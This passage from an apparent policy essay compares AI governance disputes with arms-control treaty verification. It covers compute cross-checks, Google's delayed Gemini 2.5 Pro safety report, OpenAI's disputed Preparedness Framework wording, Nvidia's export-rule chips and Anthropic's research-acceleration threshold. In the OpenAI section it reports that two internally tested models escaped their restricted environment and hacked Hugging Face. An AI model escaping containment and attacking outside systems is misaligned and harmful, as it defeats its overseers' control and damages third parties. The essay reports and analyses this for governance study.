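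Data exchange looks more promising because it allows a cross-check. In the EU, companies already have to report their compute estimate to two significant figures and describe how they made it. Under a treaty, a government could report a model's active parameters, its training tokens and the chip-hours used. In the example, the parameters and tokens give 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, while 14.4 million chip-hours at full speed would give 5.2 × 10²⁵. That implies a believable 35 percent utilization. If the figures implied 10 percent, the other side would have good reason to ask what the chips had been doing the rest of the time.

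The cross-check would fail if a government left whole sites out of its declaration, and it would expose commercial secrets. Pachocki acknowledged that even publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company. The superpowers had a similar problem with missile telemetry, but that data belonged to their own armed forces. The secrets exposed by the cross-check would mostly belong to private companies, which would lobby against sharing them.

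The parties would also need somewhere to ask questions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the EU's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. These discussions resemble the work of the Standing Consultative Commission. But Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. A joint body of two governments could not use such powers against either government.

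Such a body would still be useful for keeping the counting rules up to date. The superpowers' missiles changed over years, while a new training method can spread through the industry in months. If every new method required an amendment and a vote in each legislature, the definitions would soon be obsolete. The drafters could let the joint body revise them only by agreement, but a government whose companies had just found a way to train with compute the rules didn't count would have little reason to agree.

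## AI accusations that turned on the meaning of a rule

No treaty limits AI training, so no government can yet accuse another of breaking one. But AI companies have faced similar disputes over voluntary pledges, domestic law and their own safety policies. In the four cases below, the facts were mostly public or admitted, and the argument was over a word or a threshold.

### Google's "experimental" release

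On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a report on its safety tests. Ten months earlier, at an international summit in Seoul, Google had signed voluntary pledges, which are reprinted in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories agreed to assess a model's risks before "deploying" it, to be open about how they do so, and to explain how governments and other outsiders take part. The pledges do not define "deploying" or set a deadline for publishing anything.

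On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the report was missing because the release was "experimental", according to TIME. She said Google had already run safety tests and released such models in a limited way to collect feedback. But Google had just opened the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. It published a first model card, which describes the model and its tests, 22 days after the release, and detailed test results after 34 days.

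That August, sixty parliamentarians from across the UK signed an open letter organized by the activist group PauseAI UK. The *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and argued that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments.

The letter was right about the word, because Google's reading would let a company postpone its duties by choosing a label, and a release to hundreds of millions of people is not limited in any ordinary sense. But this helps the critics less than they seem to have thought, because the pledges ask for a risk assessment before deployment, not a published report. PauseAI's own briefing, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, is more careful than the letter. It says the late report broke the "spirit" of the pledge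 on risk assessment, and alleges an explicit violation only of the pledge to explain outside involvement.

| What the pledges ask for | What Google did | Did it break the pledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying | Said it had tested the model before release | No, if that was true |
| Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Gave the model to the UK AI Security Institute only after release | Unclear, since the wording leaves much of the choice to the company |
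| Be publicly transparent about this work | Published a short report after 22 days and a fuller one after 34 | Unclear, since there was no deadline |
| Explain how governments and other outsiders are involved | Did not answer reporters in April; answered in August | Probably, for almost five months |

The last charge is the strongest. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that Google did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model. In August Google told TIME that the British institute had received the model only after its release. Google could argue that the pledge asks for a general account of how outsiders help to assess its models, not a list of testers for each one. The text allows that reading, but Google explained little about outside assessment when it did not answer a simple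 question about its best model.

Google had also promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major public releases of models more powerful than existing ones. This pledge supports the critics' case better, because it is hard to deny that a model open to everyone has been publicly released. But Google did eventually publish a report, so the complaint was again mostly about timing.

OpenAI relied on a different definition to avoid publishing a report at all. In April 2025 it said that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. This argument fits the text of the Seoul pledges better than Google's did, because the pledges cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and OpenAI's own reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many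 benchmarks.

None of these pledges was legally binding, so Google did not commit a violation in the strict sense. At worst it broke a voluntary commitment, as the Soviet Union did when it kept building SS-20 launch positions after Brezhnev's moratorium. Nobody had the authority to rule on the charge, either. As late as November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI and that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee the institute access to new models before their release.

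### OpenAI's safety framework

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In February, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework.

The disputed rule is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Separate columns define "High" capability in cybersecurity, describe the resulting risks, and list the safeguards that OpenAI will require. For large-scale use inside the company, these include safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. The safeguards column sets no further condition, but according to the risk column, a model could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

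On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity capability. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its monitoring of the model's internal use would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against cybersecurity risks. It also called the wording of its safety framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it did not think this model had.

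The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release and could not prove that the model lacked autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn’t look ambiguous to me".

The wording is more ambiguous than Calvin acknowledged. The last column is headed "risk-specific" safeguards, which suggests that each safeguard addresses a particular risk, and the risk of escape depends on autonomy. A second table in the framework also calls for a misalignment report when a model with long-range autonomy reaches High in any category. That would be partly redundant if High cybersecurity capability were enough by itself.

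However, the column that defines the trigger does not mention autonomy, and an employee who followed the list of safeguards would have put them in place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, also read the rule this way, but added "probably". The critics' reading is more natural, though OpenAI's has some basis.

Even under OpenAI's reading, compliance depended on whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on indirect measures and expert judgment. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, and OpenAI wrote that this performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks run by the security company Irregular.

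The weakest part of OpenAI's defense is that it handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy even though its tests for that were also inconclusive.

If the critics were right about the text or about the model's autonomy, OpenAI probably committed a violation, because SB 53 made the framework binding. There is little sign of cheating, since OpenAI published most of the facts its critics used, including the shortcomings of its monitoring. But it disclosed what it meant by the rule on the day it released the model, and a rule does little to constrain a company that can announce its meaning afterwards.

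California's attorney general declined in February to confirm or deny an investigation, and no regulator appears to have ruled on the charge since. In September the state subpoenaed OpenAI over different conduct, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Two models that OpenAI was testing internally had escaped their restricted environment in late July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

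In November, California sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. The allegations resemble The Midas Project's complaint, but they are for a court to judge and are not a finding about GPT-5.3-Codex.

The Hugging Face hack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, and OpenAI has asked California to close the gap. The law could therefore apply to a disputed phrase in a safety plan but not to an actual break-in. Although the hack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy five months earlier, it makes safeguards on internal use harder to dismiss as paperwork. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by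 August OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The main limit covered a chip only if it was fast at calculating and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The measure of calculating speed was trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, and the threshold was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 4,992, and could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second, so the limit covered it.

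Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It later offered a similar version of its newer H100, called the H800, which scored roughly three times the limit on calculating speed and was still legal to sell.

Critics called this circumvention because the rule was meant to limit China's ability to train advanced AI, and the new chips were still very good for that. Nvidia answered, correctly, that the chips met the government's published test. The word "and" in that test created the loophole. The rule still had some effect, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and the slower connections hampered this. But the critics had the stronger argument about the rule's purpose.

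In October 2023 the department dropped the condition on data exchange, which brought both chips under the limit but did not make the earlier sales illegal. Nvidia had used a gap in the rules, much as the Soviet Union did with the SS-19, and in both cases the side that wanted the limit had left the gap there.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress accelerated by AI, which applies if the company either observes or expects the speed-up. On 5 November 2026 METR, which had seen internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. METR also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

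Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

The two accounts can both be right. METR's figure covers only well-specified tasks, and METR did not attribute all of the speed-up to AI. Either ground is enough to meet the threshold, so the difference does not affect whether the policy applies now, though it could affect when the policy began to apply. If the observed speed-up had already crossed the threshold by August, Anthropic was late to recognize it.

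METR's charge of understatement is a criticism of the report's accuracy, not an allegation of bad faith. Outsiders can't easily judge the charge because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said that publishing it could help other developers speed up too. That may well be true, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR, as NATO governments relied on American intelligence about the 9M729.

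### How far the comparison goes

Disputes over whether companies have complied with domestic law or voluntary pledges differ from treaty disputes between states. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the rules that their critics held them to, whereas two governments negotiate a treaty's wording and can each claim to know what the other accepted. The accusers of Google and OpenAI also worked mainly from the companies' own publications and statements and did not have to infer what happened from a faint signal. These cases therefore offer little evidence about the measurement errors that a limit on training compute would bring.

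Governments also have power over companies that they lack over one another. The Commerce Department closed the gap in its chip rule after about a year without needing Nvidia's consent. California can compel OpenAI to hand over documents, and a court can decide what SB 53 requires. If two governments disagreed about what "in conjunction with" meant in a treaty, they would have to settle it between themselves or leave it unsettled.
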